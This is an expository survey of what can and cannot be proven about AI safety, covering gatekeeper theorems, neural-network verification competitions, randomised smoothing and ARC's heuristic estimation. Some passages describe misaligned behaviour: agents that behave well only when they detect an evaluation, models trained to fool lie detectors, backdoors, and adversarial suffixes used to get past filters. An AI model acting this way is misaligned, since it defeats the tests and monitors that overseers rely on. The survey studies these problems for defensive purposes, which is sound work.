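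A verifier can decide whether a program opens a safe within *T* steps by running the program for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proved that no verifier that is always right can be much faster on every program. If one were, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code and still has time to do the opposite of the verdict. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and by the same argument, deciding whether a program on it behaves safely can take around 2ᵐ steps. Every question about a real computer's behaviour is decidable in principle, but the answer may take too long to compute.

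### Guardrails and rulebooks

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads AI-written programs and decides which may run. It covers three separate rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds, and must eventually answer every request. Each verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. For the first rule, such evidence can cover every violation but not every safe program. For each of the other two, it can cover neither every violation nor every compliant program.

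The proof also gives a specific safe program that a sound rulebook can't certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it as safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. Because a sound rulebook can't certify this program, the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's verifier.

The paper's title closely matches its theorem, but readers could easily take the title to mean that gatekeeping fails in practice. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs. Among those the simulation could classify, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all of the unsafe ones. The difficult programs are mostly ones written to defeat the gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper can reject those because few people need a program that searches for its own safety certificate.

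The theorem is also useful to people who write rules, because it shows that something a program visibly does is easier to certify than something it never does. For example, a gatekeeper can confirm that a program calls the audit system on a given input by running it until it makes the call.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result about guardrails that sit between a language model and a computer. No algorithm can block every program that has a given dangerous behaviour while allowing every program that lacks it. A finite blacklist can't block all the dangerous programs, because infinitely many share the behaviour. But a finite list of approved programs can exclude every dangerous one, so the paper's title overstates the theorem.

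The gap between the theorem and what is claimed for it is much wider in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced that the proof implies there will always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. In the paper's formal model, a policy declares some set of prompts unacceptable, and a checker confirms statements about those prompts when given a valid proof. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement it can never confirm.

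That statement is "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is more than *n* bits long", for some large *n*. The argument follows one Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. If the checker could confirm such a statement, a short program could search through prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, and then output that prompt. For *n* equal to a million, this program needs about 20 bits to record *n*, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. If that code is much shorter than a million bits, the whole program is less than a million bits long and still outputs the prompt, which contradicts the confirmed statement.

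The unprovable statement is therefore about how far anyone can compress a prompt, not whether the prompt is acceptable. A filter can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that outputs it. The proof even assumes that a program can list the unacceptable prompts. NIST's claim also can't hold for every guardrail, since a filter that blocks all prompts is useless but lets nothing harmful through. The claim may well be true of useful chatbots, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

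### Systems that modify themselves

Löb's theorem limits what a self-modifying agent can prove about its own reasoning, whereas Rice's theorem limits what an outside verifier can decide. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which it models as a fixed computable rule that turns each program into its successor. For certain rules and properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will make it gain or lose the property.

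The theorem requires that the successor's behaviour depend only on the original program's behaviour, not on its code, and that the rule producing the successor destroy the property in at least one program that has it. The program that never outputs anything must also lack the property both before and after the change. Under these conditions, "the next step changes nothing about the property" is itself a non-trivial behavioural property, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

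Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and therefore only for narrow AI. A counterexample shows that this doesn't follow. Let the property be "answers every input". Let the rule that produces each successor add 2 to every even answer, and make the program run forever wherever it would have given an odd one. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. If the first program answers 0 to every input, its successors answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that every version answers every input.

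The paper also replies to Melo and colleagues with a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. Checking one finite system is a finite task, but no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. Here, those structures represent all possible hardware. This theorem, too, rules out only a general procedure. The insertion sort proof covers lists of every finite length, and finding it did not require such a procedure.

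*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion about a gate that must accept or reject each proposed change in finite time. If proposals can refer to the gate, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, even if it is hidden or makes random choices. If the number of proposals and the length of each evaluation are limited, the gate can check every proposal, but only against the score it measures. A developer could also use a gate that accepts only changes with a valid safety proof, though it would reject some real improvements.

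### When behaviour does not reveal the goal

All these results apply even when the verifier has the complete code. Someone who sees only a system's behaviour has a different problem, a lack of information, which unlimited computing power would not solve.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, railings line the safe bridge. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it only when there are railings and otherwise takes a shortcut through it. Both can behave identically in every test, but in real use the railings are missing half the time.

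The theorem is that if two objectives produce the same behaviour in every situation a tester observes but differ elsewhere, no test of the observed behaviour can tell them apart. It assumes that such a pair exists, so it comes close to restating its own assumption, and Santos-Grueiro says it is not a universal impossibility result. Santos-Grueiro does show that the assumption is realistic, by using ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model comply perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

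A second result in the paper limits how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use. Let *I* be the amount of information that an agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and counting both as equally likely beforehand. The probability of any action then differs between them by at most

> √(2*I*)

If *I* is zero, the agent must behave the same way in both, which is a good reason to make tests realistic. If *I* is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than one in a million would require an *I* of about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the bound helps little with very rare failures.

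A proof about behaviour doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. "This agent never enters the lava" describes what the agent does on every layout, and a proof of it would hold whatever the agent's goal was. The proof would have to use the agent's code or weights, because they contain information about untested layouts that test results lack.

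## Proving properties of a trained network

A neural-network verifier takes a network with fixed weights, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It then tries to prove, directly from the weights, that every input in the range gives an output that meets the condition.

### A network with two units

The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two units compute

> *a* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *b* = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

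and its output is *y* = *a* + *b*. A unit of this kind, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, is called a ReLU. Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. A person can see that *y* is just the distance between the two inputs, so the claim is true. A verifier has to work through the layers.

The simplest method is interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each quantity could have:

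1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does *x*₂ − *x*₁.
2. So *a* lies between 0 and 1, and so does *b*.
3. So *y* lies between 0 and 2.

These bounds are sound because *y* never leaves the range, but they are loose because no input makes *y* equal 2. For *a* to be 1, *x*₁ must be 1 and *x*₂ must be 0, while for *b* to be 1, *x*₁ must be 0 and *x*₂ must be 1. Interval bounds don't account for *a* and *b* depending on the same inputs. A verifier that used only interval bounds could prove that *y* is at most 2, but would return "unknown" for the claim we want to prove.

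Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the same argument works with *a* and *b* swapped. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole range, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the range and tries again on each part. It drops a part once the bound there is tight enough to prove the claim. If the claim is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, such as the input (1, 0) for the claim that *y* never exceeds 0.9. The verifier can also split the input ranges. Cutting both in half gives four squares, and interval bounds prove that *y* is at most 1 on each.

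Verification is hard because the number of cases can be so large. If each of *n* units could be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verifiers avoid most of these combinations because a unit has only one case to check if its input is always positive or always negative over the range of network inputs being considered. When that range is small, many units meet this condition.

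Better bounds also reduce the splitting. When *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

> *y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

which proves the claim without any split, because the inputs cancel. The line is still only an approximation. At *z* = 0 it gives 0.5 where the unit gives 0, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer. The best current verifiers therefore use linear bounds and branch and bound together.

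### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. It extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, and split a unit into cases only when necessary. The paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a verification method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

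The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. One version of the translation goes like this:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. "Not C" becomes 1 − C.
2. For each clause, a unit computes max(0, 1 − the sum of its three terms). This is 0 if any of the terms is true and 1 if none is.
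3. One output adds up these units, so it is zero when every clause is satisfied.
4. A second output adds up *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) over all the variables. This is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, so it exposes fractional answers.

The claim "the two outputs are never both zero" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that could quickly settle such claims for every network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle.

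This result concerns the worst case, and many cases are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks built from puzzles like these, with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing verifiers solved all 100, even though a hundred variables have about 10³⁰ combinations of values.

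Katz's team tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible instructions. One of the ten properties the team checked is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict. This is an unusually good specification because it is precise and a pilot would care about it.

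The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139, so most of these proofs needed something stronger than one pass of linear bounds.

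### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The 2026 main track had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. A verifier scored 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks (94%), while SuperSimple solved 46%.

The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

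| Network | Weights | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turning advice | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Planned power flows and voltages stay close to their limits or within them | 68 of 69 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to pixels do not change the label | 160 of 200 |
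| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 of 200 |

The property for image classifiers is called local robustness. For a particular image, the verifier must prove that the correct label still gets the highest score when each pixel value changes by up to some amount *ε*. The proof covers an enormous number of altered images, but they are all nearly identical to the original, so it doesn't cover other photographs.

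The number of weights does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its tasks changed only a single pixel, which made them easier because most of the units kept a fixed sign. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer tasks, had also left out the easiest ones. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also harder to bound because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. For example, if *x* lies between −1 and 1, interval bounds give the same range for *x* × *x*, although the product can never be negative.

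Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. That could be an advance, but I would wait for confirmation. The α,β-CROWN team had also left out tasks for which it found counterexamples, so a program that always answered "true" might have got the same score. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that the judges marked as incorrect.

Training a network for robustness can make it easier to verify, but usually makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, networks with ordinary training label well over 90% of the test images correctly. One network trained for robustness labelled 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. This is a large loss of accuracy for protection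 against changes that most people would hardly notice.

Verifiers have bugs too. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on SoundnessBench, a set of tasks with hidden counterexamples that its own team had proposed to catch unsound verifiers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked wrong, a count that includes missing counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 tasks solved and none marked wrong. Its two developers had Claude Code write it over two months.

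A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but when a verifier answers only "true", there is nothing to check. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope eventually to require verifiers to output a proof, so that a proof checker could catch a verifier's mistakes.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, is a different method that does not require examining the network's weights. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Goldwasser and colleagues studied the same idea as a defence against backdoors.

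Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise. Let *p*A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The combined system provably gives the same label to every image within a distance of

> radius = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

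The formula comes from calculating how much an attacker could change *p*A and *p*B by moving the image a distance *r*, which moves the noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible network has a flat boundary between the labels. For that network, *p*A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/*σ*) and *p*B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/*σ*). The label is safe until these two values are equal, so setting them equal and solving for *r* gives the radius.

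For example, take *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so an attacker could shift each by about 5 brightness levels out of 255 without changing the label. For an image with 150,528 numbers, the size VGG16 takes, the same radius would allow a shift of less than one level per number.

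Nobody knows *p*A exactly, so a tester must estimate it from samples. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 95% confident that *p*A is at least 0.99. With 30,000 such copies, this lower bound would rise to 0.9999, but the radius would grow only to about 1.86. More noise also increases the radius but makes the image harder to recognise.

Because the method only runs the network, it works on networks of any size, but each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and each answer takes many runs. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the original network may still be easy to fool when used by itself.

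### Language models and the limit of size

Work on language models has started with small components. One is the sentence classifier in VNN-COMP, which is meant for uses such as recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box containing the resulting embeddings, and checked whether the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box. It did for 418 boxes and failed for 662.

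These results are useful, but they cover only the classifier, not the model that produces the embeddings. A new rewording could have an embedding outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any sentence.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most ambitious result for a complete language model in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They examined whether GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, still chooses the same next token (a word or part of a word) when the embeddings of its input change slightly. They certified for 20 of 50 inputs that the chosen token stays ahead of every other token in the model's vocabulary of about 50,000. When they compared it with only the 20 most likely tokens, they certified 45 of the inputs.

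The changes were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so no user could type any of the altered inputs. The original was the only real text in each region, and anyone can find its next token by running the model. Part of the bound also came from sampling, with a safety factor of two, so these certificates fall somewhat short of proof. I see this as progress on the mathematics of bounding transformers, but not yet as a safety guarantee.

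When the region is large enough to include real alternatives, such as synonyms, the model is often not robust across it, so no verifier can prove that it is. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words with synonyms and found that GPT-2's next token changed 21% of the time.

They also explain why nobody can simply verify a model one layer at a time and join the proofs. Each layer's outputs must fall within the input range that the next layer's proof assumes. In one GPT-2 layer, the ranges they used were about five times too small.

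Computing time also rises steeply with network size. One test on an early layer took Zhang and colleagues about 22 seconds per input on GPT-2 small and about 2,700 seconds on GPT-2 medium, which has less than three times as many weights. Memory is also a constraint because standard verifiers must fit the weights and the bounds on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split them across several processors, as developers do when training large models. This makes room for bigger networks but does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases.

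Frontier models are much larger than this. Their developers rarely publish the sizes, but Kimi K2, which anyone could download in 2025, had about a trillion weights, some 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. A frontier model also writes thousands of tokens in a row, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so a guarantee about a whole answer would have to cover all of them.

Some defences avoid the size problem by treating the model as a black box. One is erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter catches that request on its own, the attack provably fails,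 whatever the gibberish was.

The guarantee is simple and holds for a model of any size, but it becomes impractical if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 110-token prompt that includes ten inserted tokens, the defence would have to check about 50 trillion versions. A harmless request also has 21 chances to set off the filter instead of one.

### Floating-point arithmetic

The rounding of numbers, which Szász and colleagues exploited to fool every verifier they tested, also causes trouble when nobody is trying to cheat.

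Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be right, one about the exact property and the other about the relaxed one. In 2026 the judges required the input to obey the stated limits exactly and ran the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the judges did not use the result to mark another verifier's proof as wrong. These rules make the results reproducible, but they do not establish what a borderline network will do on a different machine.

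A safety margin can account for rounding error. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.001, a developer who needs the output to stay below 1 can prove that it stays below 0.999 in exact arithmetic. But it is hard to bound the rounding error for every order in which a computer might add the numbers. For a sum of 1,000 terms in the usual 32-bit format, the standard worst-case error bound is about 0.006% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the bound is more than 100%, which is too large to be useful.

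In practice, chips often add 16-bit numbers in a 32-bit format, and rounding errors mostly cancel. But a proof has to cover the worst case, and the errors pass through many layers. Large models also run on several chips at once, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other users' requests the chips are processing. The PyRAT verifier accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, so rounding is manageable for small networks on known hardware. For a frontier model, rounding would be a serious obstacle even if the model's size were not.

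### Properties that no formula captures

Faster verifiers and exact arithmetic would not settle what to prove. In VNN-COMP, a property is a set of conditions on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. The competition's newest format can also compare several networks, or several runs of the same one. It is easy to write "the score for token 4,127 is never the highest" in this way, but hard to write "the answer is honest" or "the answer is harmless", because nobody has defined either in terms of such numbers.

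Robustness is a weak substitute for correctness, because a model that gives the same false answer to every rewording of a question is perfectly robust. And sometimes a small change in the input should change the answer, as when someone adds the word "not".

Some benchmarks use a second network to express a property that nobody can write down. In one, a network generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the request. The two leading verifiers solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 tasks, on combined networks of up to 68 million weights. A proof shows only that the two networks agree. If both made the same error about how a vehicle looks at 20 metres, the proof would still succeed.

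The same would be true of a lie detector trained on a language model. A proof that the detector never goes off would be evidence of the model's honesty only to the extent that the detector catches lies, and further training could teach the model to tell lies that the detector misses.

Verification is much more convincing when a network's output is a physical command, since engineers can usually write down what the machine must not do. One set of tasks in 2026 tested the stability of a controller for a small drone that moves in two dimensions. Stability here means roughly that the controller always brings the drone back towards its target from anywhere in a given region. The two leading verifiers solved all 80 tasks, proving stability in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover whole regions of possible states, not just the surroundings of a few examples. However, they model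 the drone with a small neural network that engineers trained to imitate how a real drone moves.

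## Estimates and explanations short of proof

Exact verifiers bound a network's arithmetic without using knowledge of what the network has learned to do. Someone who knew how a network reaches its answers might prove things about it with much less calculation. Where they still couldn't find a proof, the same knowledge might help them make a good estimate of how often the network fails.

### Compact proofs

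Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, aimed to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers small enough for a computer to check every possible input. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and tried to prove a bound for each one over all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. Unlike a local robustness guarantee, such a bound covers every possible input.

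The simplest proof is to run the model on every list. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. It would be infeasible for lists of 20 numbers, since there are about 10³⁶ such lists.

Shorter proofs need an account of how the model works, and these models use a simple method. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each item in the input gets. Here it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so if a list contains a 31 and a 30, the 31 gets about 77% of their combined weight. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights and outputs the largest. The order of the list makes almost no difference.

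A proof can use this structure as follows:

1. Take a list such as 5, 12, 40, 9. The last number needs separate treatment because the model produces its answer at that position.
2. Make simpler lists from the largest number, the last number and only one of the others. Here that means lists of 40s, 9s and 5s, and lists of 40s, 9s and 12s.
3. Attention takes a weighted average, so a model that answers 40 on all these simpler lists must also answer 40 on the original.
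4. It is therefore enough to check the simpler lists, and there are far fewer of them.

This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every list, but it guarantees only 95.3% accuracy. The model gets most of the remaining 4.7% of lists right, but the proof has to count them as failures.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. The 100 that avoid going through every combination of three numbers show how quickly a bound can weaken as the proof gets shorter.

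| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with a crude bound on one minor component | 2 million | Less than 0.001% |

The averaging trick addresses a problem like the one that made interval bounds loose. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 in one case and 10 and 0 in the other, so the score is always 10. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately shows only that the score is at least 0. If it first moves the second part's average in each case to the first part, it shows that the score is at least 10. But a prover has to know which quantity the parts share, which is a fact about how the network works.

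In general, the shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the model. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. A mistaken explanation can't make the bound false, because the proof uses the worst possible value for every unexplained part of the model. The tightness of the bound can therefore measure how good the explanation is. This is useful even to people with no interest in guarantees, since it is often hard to tell a correct explanation of a network from one that is only plausible.

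### How small errors compound

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is the way unexplained errors add up. The part of the model that sets the attention weights is a product of several matrices (tables of numbers). In that product, one simple pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next, so a proof can keep that pattern and treat the rest as a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for all the small errors combining in the worst way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

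A simple sum shows why a proven bound can be much larger than the typical error. If 10,000 numbers are each off by 0.01, their total could be off by 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total will typically be off by about 1. A proof still has to allow for an error of 100 unless someone can show that the errors largely cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why they cancel.

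Later work has extended the method, but only to other small networks. In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross applied it to networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every case, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound on accuracy. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues handled a type of layer that the first models lacked by treating the sum over its units as an approximation to an integral.

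### Arguments that can be revised

One way to deal with compounding errors is to estimate their typical effect instead of allowing for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has been developing such "heuristic arguments" for several years. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the basic rule, which is to treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them, and then to revise the estimate.

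Number theorists have long reasoned this way. Suppose we want to know how often *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime when *n* is near a billion.

1. About one number in 20.7 is prime there. If the two events were independent, both numbers would be prime for about 2.3 values of *n* in every 1,000.
2. But if *n* is prime it is odd, so *n* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to 4.7.
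3. A prime *n* is also not a multiple of 3, which makes *n* + 2 more likely to be one. The estimate falls to 3.5.
4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all the larger primes bring it to 3.1.

This method predicts 3,425,308 such pairs below a billion, which is very close to the true number, 3,424,506, even though the argument isn't a proof. But anyone who had stopped after considering odd and even numbers would have got an estimate about 50% too high, with no sign that anything was missing. A valid proof, by contrast, stays valid whatever anyone discovers later.

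Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that takes a quantity and some arguments about it and returns an estimate. Their main open problem is to find one that accepts intuitively valid arguments but not spurious ones. For example, someone could mislead a naive algorithm by pointing out only the connections that push the estimate in the direction they want.

### Surprise accounting

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete using surprise accounting, which measures how much the explanation leaves to luck. An outcome with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ has *k* bits of surprise. If a network gets 20 yes-or-no questions right, someone who assumes it is guessing has 20 bits of surprise to explain. An explanation can lower this figure, but any coincidences it relies on count towards the total. ARC regards a network as fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation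 used to select the network during training.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) works this out for a network with ten weights that reads two numbers and says which is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation has three sources of surprise:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size, account for 14 bits.
- In four regions of the input, one of two coefficients has to be larger than the other, which adds 4 bits.
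- In two more regions, the coefficients have to agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, which adds 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits. The explanation predicts an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or one in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate and takes only a handful of operations to calculate. ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits of optimisation, but it has not measured this.

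Networks get harder to understand very quickly as they grow. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but it doesn't understand one with 432, and Kimi K2 has more than two billion times as many as that. The 432-weight network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 units do. One, for instance, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. This was enough for them to design a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate, but not to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as random tests can. ARC would consider matching random tests a major breakthrough.

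### Estimating rare outputs

Random tests are hard to beat for measuring ordinary accuracy, but they are useless for very rare failures. Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model's output has some property when that property is too rare to show up in random tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied how often random text of a certain kind would make a particular token the top choice of small transformers with one, two or four layers. The researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the correct probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then allowed to run the model only 65,536 times. In that many random samples, an output with a probability of one in ten million would not appear at all 99% of the time.

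The study compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that produce the output, makes similar inputs more common, and corrects for the change. If a trigger appears 1,000 times as often as it should, each occurrence counts as a thousandth.
- **Activation extrapolation** uses the network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. One version splits these numbers into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 runs then give 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the output even if no real run did.

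Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it works only if its search finds inputs that cause the failure, and no efficient search can find the trigger for a signature backdoor. Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure. Extrapolating from sampled prompts doesn't need one either, but it ignores the network's internal structure.

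*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one input in ten gives the target token a score above some level, one in ten of those passes a higher level, and so on. After seven levels, the estimate is one in ten million. The paper also proposes a better way to evaluate estimation methods, because an underestimate can hide a real danger while an overestimate wastes an auditor's time.

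Researchers can check estimates for these models because they can run the models a few billion times and easily recognise a token. A catastrophe is much harder to define than a token, and its probability may be too low for anyone to check.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC has since focused on theory. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, describes a move to simpler networks with random weights. In 2025 the group adopted the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that a method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time.

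Averaging *n* random samples gives an expected squared error of *V*/*n*, where *V* is the variance of the output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator that achieves this error, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and doesn't have to be human-readable. The estimator has to handle many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

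The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has not formally defined the term, but it roughly means that the estimator never assumes a network will behave on unseen inputs as it did on those already seen. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only those 100 inputs out of 2²⁰ and returns about 0.0001, unless the explanation gives a reason to expect more. This prevents a model from being trusted merely because it behaves well when tested, although ignoring the pattern seems perverse.

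The most successful method so far calculates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations in each layer from those in the layer before. If the input to a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. One line of algebra gives this exact value, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026) reports an algorithm that extends this method to many-layered networks with random weights and beats sampling on average. ARC has also solved some related problems about random mathematical objects and started a public contest to improve its algorithms.

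These are real advances, but a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has little structure to explain. For trained networks, the 2025 results were partial and covered a very wide two-layer network in which only the second layer learns. As of June 2026, ARC still didn't fully understand any non-trivial example of describing a network's learned structure and using that description in an estimate. Winer says continued failure at this would be "a huge red flag".

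### How an estimate can be wrong unnoticed

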